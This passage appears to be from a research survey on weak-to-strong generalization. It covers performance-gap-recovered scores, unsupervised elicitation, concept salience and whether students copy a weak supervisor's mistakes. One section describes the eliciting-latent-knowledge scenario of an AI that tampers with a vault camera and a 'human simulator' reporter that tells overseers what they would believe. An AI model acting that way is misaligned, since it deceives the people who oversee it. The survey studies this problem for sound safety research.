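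| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels closed more than 95% of the distance between zero-shot prompting and gold labels. A researcher who had tested only zero-shot prompting would have concluded that the model needed a supervisor. If a weak supervisor had 65% accuracy on the misconceptions task, ICM would get a PGR of 0.96 without using any of that supervisor's labels.

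The blog task is a rare case in which the weak supervisors are people. Five annotators guessed the author's gender correctly on 60% of a test sample, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate. Prompting the model with those labels elicited less of its ability than using ICM without them.

High-quality human labels still helped in one experiment. The team trained two reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet, one on 5,000 human comparisons and one on labels from ICM. The human-supervised model was more accurate on average, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. Yet chat assistants trained with the two reward models did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. A third reward model graded the assistants, so these results don't show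 how people would rate them.

### How much random labels can do

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM mattered. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold labels. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show the model what kind of question to expect and that it should answer "True" or "False". When the task was comparing responses, a single example with a random label came within a point of gold-label prompts.

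The range rose to between 83% and 100% when the method also used the model's predictions as examples in the next round of prompts and removed contradictions. These percentages are measured from zero-shot accuracy rather than a weak supervisor's accuracy, so they aren't PGRs.

The same work gives reasons to be careful with ICM's own numbers. For the misconceptions task, the rule against contradictions grouped answers by their gold labels, so the search had indirect access to those labels. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one run, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and without gold labels nobody would have known when to stop. The broader finding is more secure, because much simpler methods also came close to gold labels.

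The answer depends on how many gold labels the comparison uses. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly either didn't improve or collapsed. They think larger training runs teach the model something new. A ceiling set by training on that much data therefore partly measures what the model was taught, and elicitation alone would not reach it.

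Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, had earlier started from random labels in a similar way. Their model labeled a training set, and its most confident answers became the examples in the next prompt. On 17 classification tasks with eight examples per prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 40.7 zero-shot, 50.3 with random labels, 56.6 with gold labels and 63.2 after several rounds of using its own. (The score is macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight.)

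The method's first examples can be wrong, but they have to show the model what it should be doing. On grade-school math problems, the method reached more than 50% when it started from several kinds of examples with faulty reasoning. With irrelevant examples, it stayed at about 3%, below the zero-shot score of 44.3%.

Training on random labels works like a placebo in a drug trial, because it keeps the procedure and removes the information. Language models can similarly improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of the same model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more on average than the other. Researchers should therefore run a random-label control on the student they are testing, since a result from another model may not apply.

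### Weak labels only where the student is unsure

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) combines the student's own labels with the supervisor's. A classifier estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to a question. If the probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

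The classifier needs gold labels, which come from a different dataset of science questions. The researchers have the student answer those questions, check its answers, and train the classifier to predict which questions the student gets right.

With a model of 1.8 billion parameters supervising one of 14 billion, the PGRs were:

| Training method | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Commonsense reading |
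|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training on weak labels | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted weak labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Student's own labels where it is confident | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

On commonsense reading, the whole improvement over basic training disappears when the student no longer uses its own labels. PGR more than doubled there because the researchers relied less on the weak supervisor. Someone who treated PGR as a measure of how much the supervisor had conveyed would conclude instead that it had conveyed more.

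The gold labels from the other dataset also helped a little by themselves. When Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict which questions it would get right but didn't use those predictions to choose labels, PGR on commonsense reading was still 0.30. They never trained the student on its own labels alone, so we can't tell how much the weak labels contributed to the best scores. The approach also depends on predicting which questions the student will get right, and a classifier trained on science questions did no better than chance at this on grade-school math problems.

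### What is left for the supervisor

A weak supervisor can supply knowledge that the student lacks. Goel and colleagues looked for this by sorting questions by whether the supervisor and a strong model trained on gold labels each got them right. If a student does well on questions that only the supervisor got right, it has probably learned something from the supervisor. They found some such transfer, but overall the student's answers resembled the gold-trained model's more than the supervisor's.

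A human supervisor of a superhuman model would probably have less knowledge to add, but could still specify which of several concepts they want.

Wen and colleagues built a task to show this. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. However well the model understood poetry, it could not have inferred this preference from the poems or the question, but it could have learned it from labels, even if many of them were wrong.

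Naming the intended concept in the prompt isn't always enough to elicit it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods they tested gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. In a second dataset, most methods meant to identify sexually explicit comments matched the toxicity labels at least as well. The researchers suspect that the methods find whichever concept is most salient to the model.

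Choosing between concepts may take very little supervision. Suppose an unsupervised method finds two ways to label political statements, one by truth and one by leaning. A supervisor then labels 100 statements on which the two disagree, and is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of the labels will favor truth about 97% of the time. So a supervisor barely better than a coin toss can still point the model to the right concept, which the model then applies using its own knowledge.

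The calculation fails if the supervisor's errors are related to the competing concept. A supervisor who tends to believe statements from one party could easily pick political leaning by mistake. Canavan and colleagues showed that the choice can go wrong without a supervisor, but they didn't test any weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show that a weak supervisor would fix it. They tried training on gold labels from an easier task, comparing numbers, but this didn't reliably help.

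Even in "unsupervised" methods, people write the task description, decide which answers contradict each other and collect the examples. The forum post announcing ICM, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, acknowledges that the method still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles for the model). A commenter who was replicating the work thought that words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts accounted for much of its success. On standard benchmarks, a few such words are usually enough to identify the task, so the weak labels have little left to specify. A high PGR on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that weak labels could convey something the prompt leaves out.

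### Reporting the baseline next to PGR

Researchers could make PGR much easier to interpret by reporting a second number beside it, calculated with the no-supervisor baseline in place of the student:

recovered without the supervisor = (baseline − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In the first example, PGR is 0.80 and the share of the gap recovered without the supervisor is 0.72. Now suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have the same scores, but the strong model follows the wrong concept without labels and gets only 50%. PGR is still 0.80, but the share recovered without the supervisor is −0.40, so the recovery depended entirely on the weak labels. Since the comparison can favor the supervisor, it is a fair test of the charge that PGR measures elicitation.

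Reporting both numbers, with the accuracies used to calculate them, is safer than combining the two into the share of the remaining gap that the student recovers. In the first example, that share would be 2 of 7 points, or 0.29, but a one-point error in the student's accuracy would change it by 0.14, compared with 0.04 for PGR.

The baseline should be the best available unsupervised method, run on the same strong model and unlabeled examples. In their 2026 experiments with AI agents, Wen and colleagues already report results for zero-shot prompting and unsupervised elicitation alongside methods that use weak labels.

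A careless prompt also makes the supervisor look more useful than it was, by understating what the model can do without it. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on the blog task, 10 points higher than the original figure, possibly because the prompts differed. They also found that a stray space at the end of the original prompts probably lowered performance. But researchers should choose the prompt on other tasks, because trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best against gold labels is also supervision.

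## Do results on concepts humans know well carry over to superhuman tasks?

The word "truthful" works in a prompt because the model has read a great deal about truth. Most published PGRs come from benchmarks on similarly familiar concepts, such as sentiment, simple science and everyday morality. But judging a superhuman model's work might require concepts that nobody has written about. If weak labels can draw out only familiar concepts, a high PGR on today's benchmarks is poor evidence about superhuman tasks.

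### Measuring salience

Salience is how readily researchers can draw a concept out of a pretrained model. Burns and colleagues measured it both by testing how well the model did a task from a prompt, as in the no-supervisor baselines, and by training a linear probe.

A probe only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes from an input, and compares the total with a cutoff. A weighted sum can't do much reasoning, so if a probe does well, the distinction it draws was probably already in the activations.

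On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared probes on the model's final activations with fine-tuning of the whole model:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with gold labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with gold labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on gold labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 6 of the 10 points between the gold-label probe and full fine-tuning. Although the weak labels contained many errors, training on them made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The 78% probe also did noticeably better than the basic weakly supervised student, so the student's activations contained information about the right answers that its own answers didn't reflect.

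This is some of the best evidence that weak labels elicit a concept the model already has. But the probe needed gold labels, so nobody could use it on a task that people can't check. The comparison also had no random-label control, so some of the 6 points might have come from training on the task's questions and format, regardless of the labels.

Salience may also predict when weak supervision will work. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took snapshots saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each on a smaller model's labels for which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat the smaller model. Later ones did, and their accuracy then leveled off and fluctuated.

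The accuracy of a linear probe on a snapshot predicted the student's performance well. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, it explained about 90% of the variation in student performance (R² ≈ 0.90) and was a better predictor than the usual measure of pretraining progress. However, the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations, so they were nearly the same as the probes except for the labels they were trained on. The correlation might be weaker for students trained by fine-tuning the whole model.

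### Making a concept more salient

Burns and colleagues used generative fine-tuning, which is further training in predicting text, to test whether low salience explained the low PGR on reward modeling. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict every response in the conversations, without the ratings, including the responses people had liked least.

Earlier research found that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews learned to represent sentiment clearly without any sentiment labels.

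PGR rose by 10 to 20 points even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When Burns and colleagues also used gold labels to decide when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, close to the results on chess and language tasks.

The result supports the salience explanation, but Burns and colleagues note that some of the responses could have come from people or from stronger models. The student may therefore have learned things from those responses that its weak supervisor couldn't have taught it. For a superhuman task, the equivalent training text would be superhuman work, which probably only the models themselves could supply.

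### Pretraining leakage

The same concern applies to pretraining, on a much larger scale. Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their science datasets. People discuss many of the other tasks on online forums, at least indirectly. By contrast, they write, future models "may never directly observe superhuman alignment-relevant capabilities". A model might acquire such abilities through reinforcement learning, for example, without descriptions or demonstrations of them in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues think these abilities could be harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic.

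Their vision experiment partly avoided this problem, since the students had seen no labels in pretraining and still beat AlexNet. But ImageNet's categories, such as animals and vehicles, mostly look different from one another, so a model that learns to describe photos well is likely to separate many of them even without labels. The experiment shows that a student doesn't need to have seen the answers, but it is weaker evidence about concepts that don't stand out in the data.

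Abram Demski (2025), who wrote the forum post with the textbook comparison, draws a stronger conclusion. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Weak-to-strong training works because pretraining has already given the strong model something close to the desired behavior.
2. Weak labels shift the model toward the closest good behavior in its pretraining data.
3. The best the method can produce is therefore roughly the best work in that data, which in many fields means top human performance.
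4. For the same reason, the method should work only on the kinds of cases that the data contains.

If Demski is right, a PGR of 1 on a benchmark would be weak evidence about superhuman tasks, because the reason for the success wouldn't apply to them. He doesn't claim the limit is absolute. Neural networks also have tendencies that come from their design rather than their data, and these sometimes help, as when chatbots give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before. Weak-to-strong training could therefore exceed human performance, but it would rely on what he calls the network's "alien" tendencies.

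The third step also needs a correction, because a model trained on transcripts of chess games can sometimes play better than every player in them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports this result and proves that it can happen when the model strongly favors the moves to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose that each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of twenty bad moves, each equally often. The best move is then the most common, at 40% compared with 3% for each bad move. A model that learns these frequencies and always plays the most common move will play the best move every time.

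So a model can outperform the best player in the data. But here it does so by removing the players' scattered errors, which requires no concept they lacked. If every player misjudges a position in the same way, the most common move will be wrong too.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

People who can't judge superhuman work in general may still judge the easier cases correctly. If a model trained on easy cases also improves on hard ones, researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles with gold labels, so mistakes in the labels couldn't explain a failure to generalize.

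They used puzzles from the chess website Lichess, which rates each puzzle's difficulty by how people do on it. They trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. On average across the test, the models did well and beat zero-shot prompting. They often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, up to a rating of 1500 or more. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than zero-shot prompting, and sometimes slightly worse.

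The ratings reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, but the model had to find only the first move, so they are an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. Still, the result is a bad sign for superhuman tasks, because the training failed to help on the problems where help would matter most.

Results were better on language tasks. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare questions by difficulty and trained students on the easiest 30% or 50%. The students generalized very well to harder questions. But GPT-4's ratings were probably noisy. It tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though some were easier for small models because they gave more context. If the "easy" training set contained many hard questions, the good results on hard questions are less impressive.

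Newer studies disagree about how far training on easy problems goes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorts questions into ten levels of difficulty and finds that the benefit of training on one level shrinks as the test questions get further from it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) finds that models trained on small problems involving networks of connected points also improved on larger ones, with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. That exception matters because basic weak-to-strong training is plain supervised fine-tuning on weak labels.

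Perhaps the results differ because a larger problem of this kind mostly requires more of the same steps, while a hard chess puzzle may depend on an idea that no easy puzzle contains. Superhuman tasks could be of either kind. Checking a million lines of code for a well-known type of mistake is more like the larger problem, and recognizing a new type of attack is more like the hard chess puzzle.

### When another concept is more salient

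A model can represent a concept well and still give answers that follow a different one. Canavan and colleagues studied this and two related difficulties in early 2026, using Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained:

| Difficulty | Data | Model size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another concept is more salient than the intended one | Math solutions, political statements, online comments | 8 billion parameters | Most methods followed the more salient concept |
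| One answer is much more common in the training data | Math solutions, sequences of computer commands | 8 billion for math, 8 and 70 billion for commands | Mixed on math, mostly poor on commands |
| Some questions have no right answer | Math solutions mixed with political opinions | 70 billion | Methods were about as confident on opinions as on math |

Some of the methods only prompted the model, for example by reusing its earlier predictions as examples in the next prompt. Others trained linear probes without labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a probe to give the two versions opposite and confident scores. Another method used gold labels to train a probe on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to the harder tasks.

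In the first math test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school problem. The researchers added an irrelevant cue to one solution at random:

- **A professor's opinion:** when the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the answers, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points.
- **Odd punctuation:** when one solution had extra exclamation points and other marks, most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy.
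- **Verb tense:** when one solution used the past or future tense, most methods stayed within 2 points.

The researchers think the professor's opinion did the most harm because agreeing with someone is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

Most methods classified the political statements by political leaning and the online comments by toxicity, even when the prompt asked for something else. No method avoided this mistake on both datasets. One that combined many probes avoided it only on the political statements, and the one that reused the model's own predictions avoided it only on the comments.

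The second set of tests varied how many of the training examples were correct or safe. This matters because people who train a model to spot malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on. On math, two of the unsupervised probes did surprisingly well when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. On sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, nearly every method did poorly when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The best ROC AUC was 0.87, from the 70-billion-parameter model with the probe trained on comparing numbers, which never uses the command data. The same probe got only 0.67 with the smaller model.

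The third test mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions a high score, wrong solutions a low score, and opinions a score in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

relative confidence on math = ½ × variance of the math scores / variance of all the scores

Half of the scores are for math solutions and half are for opinions. If both sets of scores are spread out in the same way, the ratio is 0.5. If the opinion scores have the same average as the math scores but a tenth of the variance, the ratio is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

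Every method that didn't use gold labels for the task scored below 0.6, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes two ways this happened. Some methods learned to tell math from politics, which lowers the ratio by pushing the two groups of scores apart. Others treated opinions as factual questions. The method that reused the model's own predictions marked all the liberal opinions as correct.

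These failures happened even though the methods had some help from gold labels, which the researchers used to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true" and to choose which layer of the model to read. On a real superhuman task, that help would be missing, and people might not notice that the method had found the wrong concept.

The study didn't test any method that fine-tunes the model, including weak-to-strong training, so weakly supervised students might do better. But the confidence loss reinforces whatever the student is already confident about, and Canavan and colleagues consider it similar to some of the techniques they tested.

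The results do show that a concept's familiarity isn't enough. Few concepts appear more often in human writing than truth, but the model still followed political leaning instead. On a superhuman task, the competing concept could be what people believe, which a model trained on human text will have learned extremely well.

### What the theories assume

Mathematical work on weak-to-strong training also depends on what pretraining has already done. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a simplified reward model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the true reward is a sum of K parts, one for each task:

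r*(x) = r₁*(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K*(θ_K · x)

The direction θ_k is the combination of the input's numbers that matters for task k. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a smaller space with s dimensions, but hasn't found the direction itself.

Awano and Suzuki prove that training on a weak model's labels can find the right direction in about s^1.5 steps, ignoring smaller factors, where s is the dimension of the subspace that contains the direction. This number doesn't depend on the dimension of the full space. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the strong model keeps what it knew about other tasks.

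In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, weak supervision closely aligned suitable parts of the strong model with the right direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on accurate labels hadn't finished after 20 million steps, and it had overwritten much of what the model had learned about a related task. But the setup favored weak supervision, because the weakly supervised model trained mostly on inputs from the relevant region, while the other model had to search the whole space.

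The theory suggests that generative fine-tuning may have succeeded by concentrating the student on the relevant inputs. But two of its assumptions limit what it can show about superhuman tasks. One is that pretraining has already found the general area where the concept lies. If it hasn't, the proof doesn't apply.

The second is that the weak supervisor has nearly found the right direction. The theorem guarantees that the student will also come close to it, but never closer than the supervisor's error allows. When Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor, they mean that it learns the task and also keeps its other abilities. PGR counts only performance on the task, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a PGR above 0. The theorem also covers only small two-layer networks and the directions they learn, not the accuracy of their final answers.

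Yao and colleagues use a different simplified model, in which pretraining finds the strongest pattern in the data and fine-tuning starts from there. In their simulations, a student beat its supervisor only if this pattern was close enough to the concept the task required. When the two were unrelated, pretraining was no better than a random start. Their proof guarantees success only when the student starts within a few degrees of the right direction, but students in the simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. If real models are similar, the pretraining data doesn't have to contain the intended concept, but it does have to contain something related.

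An earlier proof, in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, also starts from a concept that the pretrained model already contains. Even then, it shows that basic fine-tuning has fundamental limits, which a more elaborate method of refining the labels overcomes. None of these theories can establish whether a language model contains the concepts that superhuman tasks will require.

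### Must a superhuman model know what makes its work good?

Optimists would argue that a model that reliably produces excellent work must represent how it differs from mediocre work, even if no one has written about the difference, because the model needs some way to tell them apart. Burns and colleagues reasoned the same way about models that write complicated code.

At least in chess, a superhuman system can contain concepts that are missing from human writing, and people can extract some of them. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so its knowledge can't have come from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from it, and their analysis suggests that some of these go beyond what human players know. They then showed four top grandmasters positions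 that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

But Schut and colleagues used a method designed to extract concepts, rather than training on weak labels. The concepts also helped AlphaZero win, which is what it was trained to do. A model is likely to represent whatever its training rewards, but that may not include everything people care about. A model trained to design drugs that attach to a certain protein has to represent how well a drug attaches, but not whether the drug will damage patients' livers ten years later.

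The task with poems about the sun illustrates the same problem. The optimistic reply is therefore stronger for qualities the model needs to do the work than for qualities that matter only to the people it works for, and many safety concerns involve the latter.

There is also a middle case, in which people understand a concept well but can't apply it as accurately as a model can. For example, unsupervised elicitation did much better than human annotators at guessing a blogger's gender. Wen and colleagues also found that their method did moderately worse than gold labels at telling true answers from common misconceptions with an 8-billion-parameter model, but about equally well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that familiar concepts may get easier to elicit as models improve.

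Much of what people want from superhuman models may fall into this middle case. Programmers know what a security hole is, even if they can't find one in a million lines of code. Benchmark results are more relevant in this case because the supervisor and the model share the concept and differ only in how well they apply it. Researchers can test this by planting known types of security hole in code. They can't plant a type that nobody has thought of, but a type discovered after the model's pretraining ended would come close.

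## Can the score tell whether the student copies the supervisor's mistakes?

A programmer who knows what a security hole is can still miss one. A model trained on that programmer's labels might learn to recognize security holes, or only those the programmer would notice. Basic training rewards the model for copying the labels, but a model that copies them perfectly gets a PGR of 0.

A PGR above 0 therefore shows that the student didn't copy everything. To find out how much it copied, researchers usually look at student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer.

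### The human simulator

The worry about copying is older than PGR. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan can produce a good-looking video by tampering with the camera. The AI must take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it has information about the tampering. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

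People can label only cases simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters would fit those labels:

- **Direct translator:** it takes what the model has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- **Human simulator:** it works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In simple cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. If people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better, because it predicts the mistakes too. Weak labels contain many mistakes, so this problem applies directly to weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, basic training would produce perfect imitation of the weak supervisor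 and a PGR of 0.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural thing for a model to learn, and they don't claim that training will usually produce a human simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they found no way to rule out that training would produce one.

PGR would detect a student that simulates its weak supervisor exactly, but not one that simulates the people who wrote the gold labels, because that student would match those labels and get a high score.

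### The same score with different amounts of copying

Suppose a supervisor gets 70% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and the ceiling model gets 90%. Three students all get 83%, so each has a PGR of 0.65:

| | Supervisor's 300 mistakes that it repeats | New mistakes | Agreement with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 135 | 35 | 80% |
| Student B | 170 | 0 | 87% |
| Student C | 0 | 170 | 53% |

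Student A matches the supervisor on 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 45% of its errors. Student B matches it on all of its correct answers and about 57% of its errors. Student C repeats none of the supervisor's errors but makes many others.

The difference could matter a lot on harder questions. If the supervisor got only 40% of them right and each student kept following it at the same rates, A would get 71%, B 66% and C 90%. Real students might not keep the same rates, but nobody could tell from the original PGR of 0.65 that their results could diverge.

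Accuracy limits how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student can repeat, because every repeated mistake is a wrong answer. If the supervisor made 300 mistakes, a student with 170 wrong answers can have repeated at most 170 of them. A student that matched the ceiling would have 100 wrong answers, so it could have repeated at most a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

If researchers also report agreement, anyone can calculate the rest. On a task with two possible answers:

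share of supervisor's mistakes repeated = ½ × [1 + (agreement − student's accuracy) / (1 − supervisor's accuracy)]

For student A, this is ½ × (1 − 0.03/0.30), or 0.45. The formula doesn't work with more than two possible answers, because the two models can then give different wrong answers.

A student can repeat the supervisor's mistakes without copying them, though, because some questions are hard for both models. If all 100 of the ceiling model's mistakes were on questions the supervisor also got wrong, the two would agree on 80% of the questions, even though the ceiling model wasn't trained on weak labels. A fairer measure of copying would compare the student with the ceiling model on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

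### How much did real students copy?

Burns and colleagues found high agreement between student and supervisor after basic training in all three settings. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which they take as a sign that students imitate some of the supervisor's errors. This is weak evidence on its own, since a ceiling model could show the same pattern.

Students' accuracy often peaked and then fell during training, which is more convincing evidence of copying. Question difficulty can't explain the fall, because the students had answered more of the same questions correctly earlier in the same run.

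The confidence loss substantially reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mostly by making students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers because the larger models had more capacity to fit the weak labels and were trained to fit them, without early stopping. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier studies had also found that models have trouble matching other models' predictions even when they have enough capacity.

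But on yes-or-no questions, the finding means that larger students are more accurate where the supervisor is wrong. Larger models trained on gold labels would probably be more accurate there too, so some of the trend might appear even if size had no effect on copying.

Goel and colleagues come closer to separating copying from difficulty. They looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong and a copy of the strong model trained on gold labels got right. On average, the weakly supervised student got 71.9% of these right and repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. Some of those repeated mistakes could come from chance differences between training runs, but the strong model was clearly able to answer the questions. The average accuracies in this experiment give a PGR of about 0.46. The students trained with the confidence loss, so training without it might have led to more copying.

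Greater similarity was correlated with smaller gains, at −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the original relationship may come from that difference.

Reducing imitation doesn't always improve the student. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students became worse at reproducing the original labels, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate. Stronger dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, made no significant difference either.

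### Which mistakes does a student learn?

The experiments with flipped labels showed that equally accurate labels can have very different effects. Burns and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with simple linear classifiers. They took a mid-sized language model's internal activations on science questions and let each supervisor use only a subset of between 10 and 1,000 features. The student could use all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly.

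They tried three kinds of labels:

- **Labels from a supervisor with fewer features:** the student did little better than the supervisor, and agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy.
- **Gold labels with random flips, equally accurate overall:** the student did much better than its labels.
- **Labels from the 300-feature supervisor, with random flips added:** the student came close to the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips.

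In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept most of the systematic ones. A student can therefore have a PGR above 0 without improving on its supervisor's underlying judgment. Suppose a supervisor follows a rule that is right 80% of the time, but randomly gives the opposite answer on 10% of questions. Its accuracy is 74%. A student that learns the rule and applies it consistently gets 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 6/16, or about 0.38, although the student has learned every systematic mistake in the rule.

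People are inconsistent as well as biased, so a human simulator could get a positive PGR in the same way. It would only have to predict what people usually conclude, without their occasional mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then made copying as easy as possible. They included the supervisor's answer in every question and asked for the student's own answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with basic training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A few tasks still showed a clear improvement with the confidence loss.

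This is an extreme test, because a real student would have to predict its supervisor's answer instead of reading it in the question. But it shows that the confidence loss, the best method on the original language tasks, does little to stop the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes when the supervisor's answer is obvious.

### The misfit theorem

Mathematical work gives one explanation for why a student might fail to copy. The main theorem of *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur, is about tasks with numerical answers:

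student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each error is the average squared difference from the right answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

The proof treats every possible way of answering the questions as a point. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor.

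The student, the supervisor and the right answers form a triangle. If the right answers are reachable and the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. Otherwise, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly toward the right answers. Because the angle is at least 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the squared distance from the supervisor to the right answers is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

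For example, if the right answers are at (0, 0), the supervisor is at (3, 4) and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis, the closest the student can get to the supervisor is (3, 0). The supervisor's squared error is 25, the misfit is 16 and the student's squared error is 9. The ceiling's error is 0, so PGR calculated from squared errors is 16/25, or 0.64.

The student copied all of the horizontal part of the supervisor's error and left out the vertical part because it couldn't reproduce it. If it had been able to reach every point in the plane, it would have landed on the supervisor and got a PGR of 0. In this theory, the student copies as much of the supervisor's error as it can, and improves on the supervisor only because it can't copy the rest.

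Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their theory, a student outperforms its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. For example, if a student treats similar questions alike, it can't learn a wrong answer to one without also getting the others wrong.

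To illustrate their result about shared features, Dong and colleagues describe a supervisor that identifies a car's brand from its design and a student that identifies it from the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about design look like random noise to the student.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem has four main assumptions:

1. Errors are squared differences, as on tasks with numerical answers.
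2. The strong model can represent the right answers exactly.
3. The functions it can learn form a convex set. This is true when researchers train only a final linear layer, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole model.
4. Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels.

A second theorem in the same paper allows for a student that can only approximate the right answers and has limited data, but it adds error terms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. When the functions the strong model can learn don't form a convex set, they study weighted averages of several strong models, with an error term that disappears as the number of models grows.

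In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain was usually close to the misfit. The tasks included predicting properties of molecules, grading students' essays and rating French reviews. The match was less exact on some of the molecule data. In a few cases, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the extra error terms were too large to ignore in those cases.

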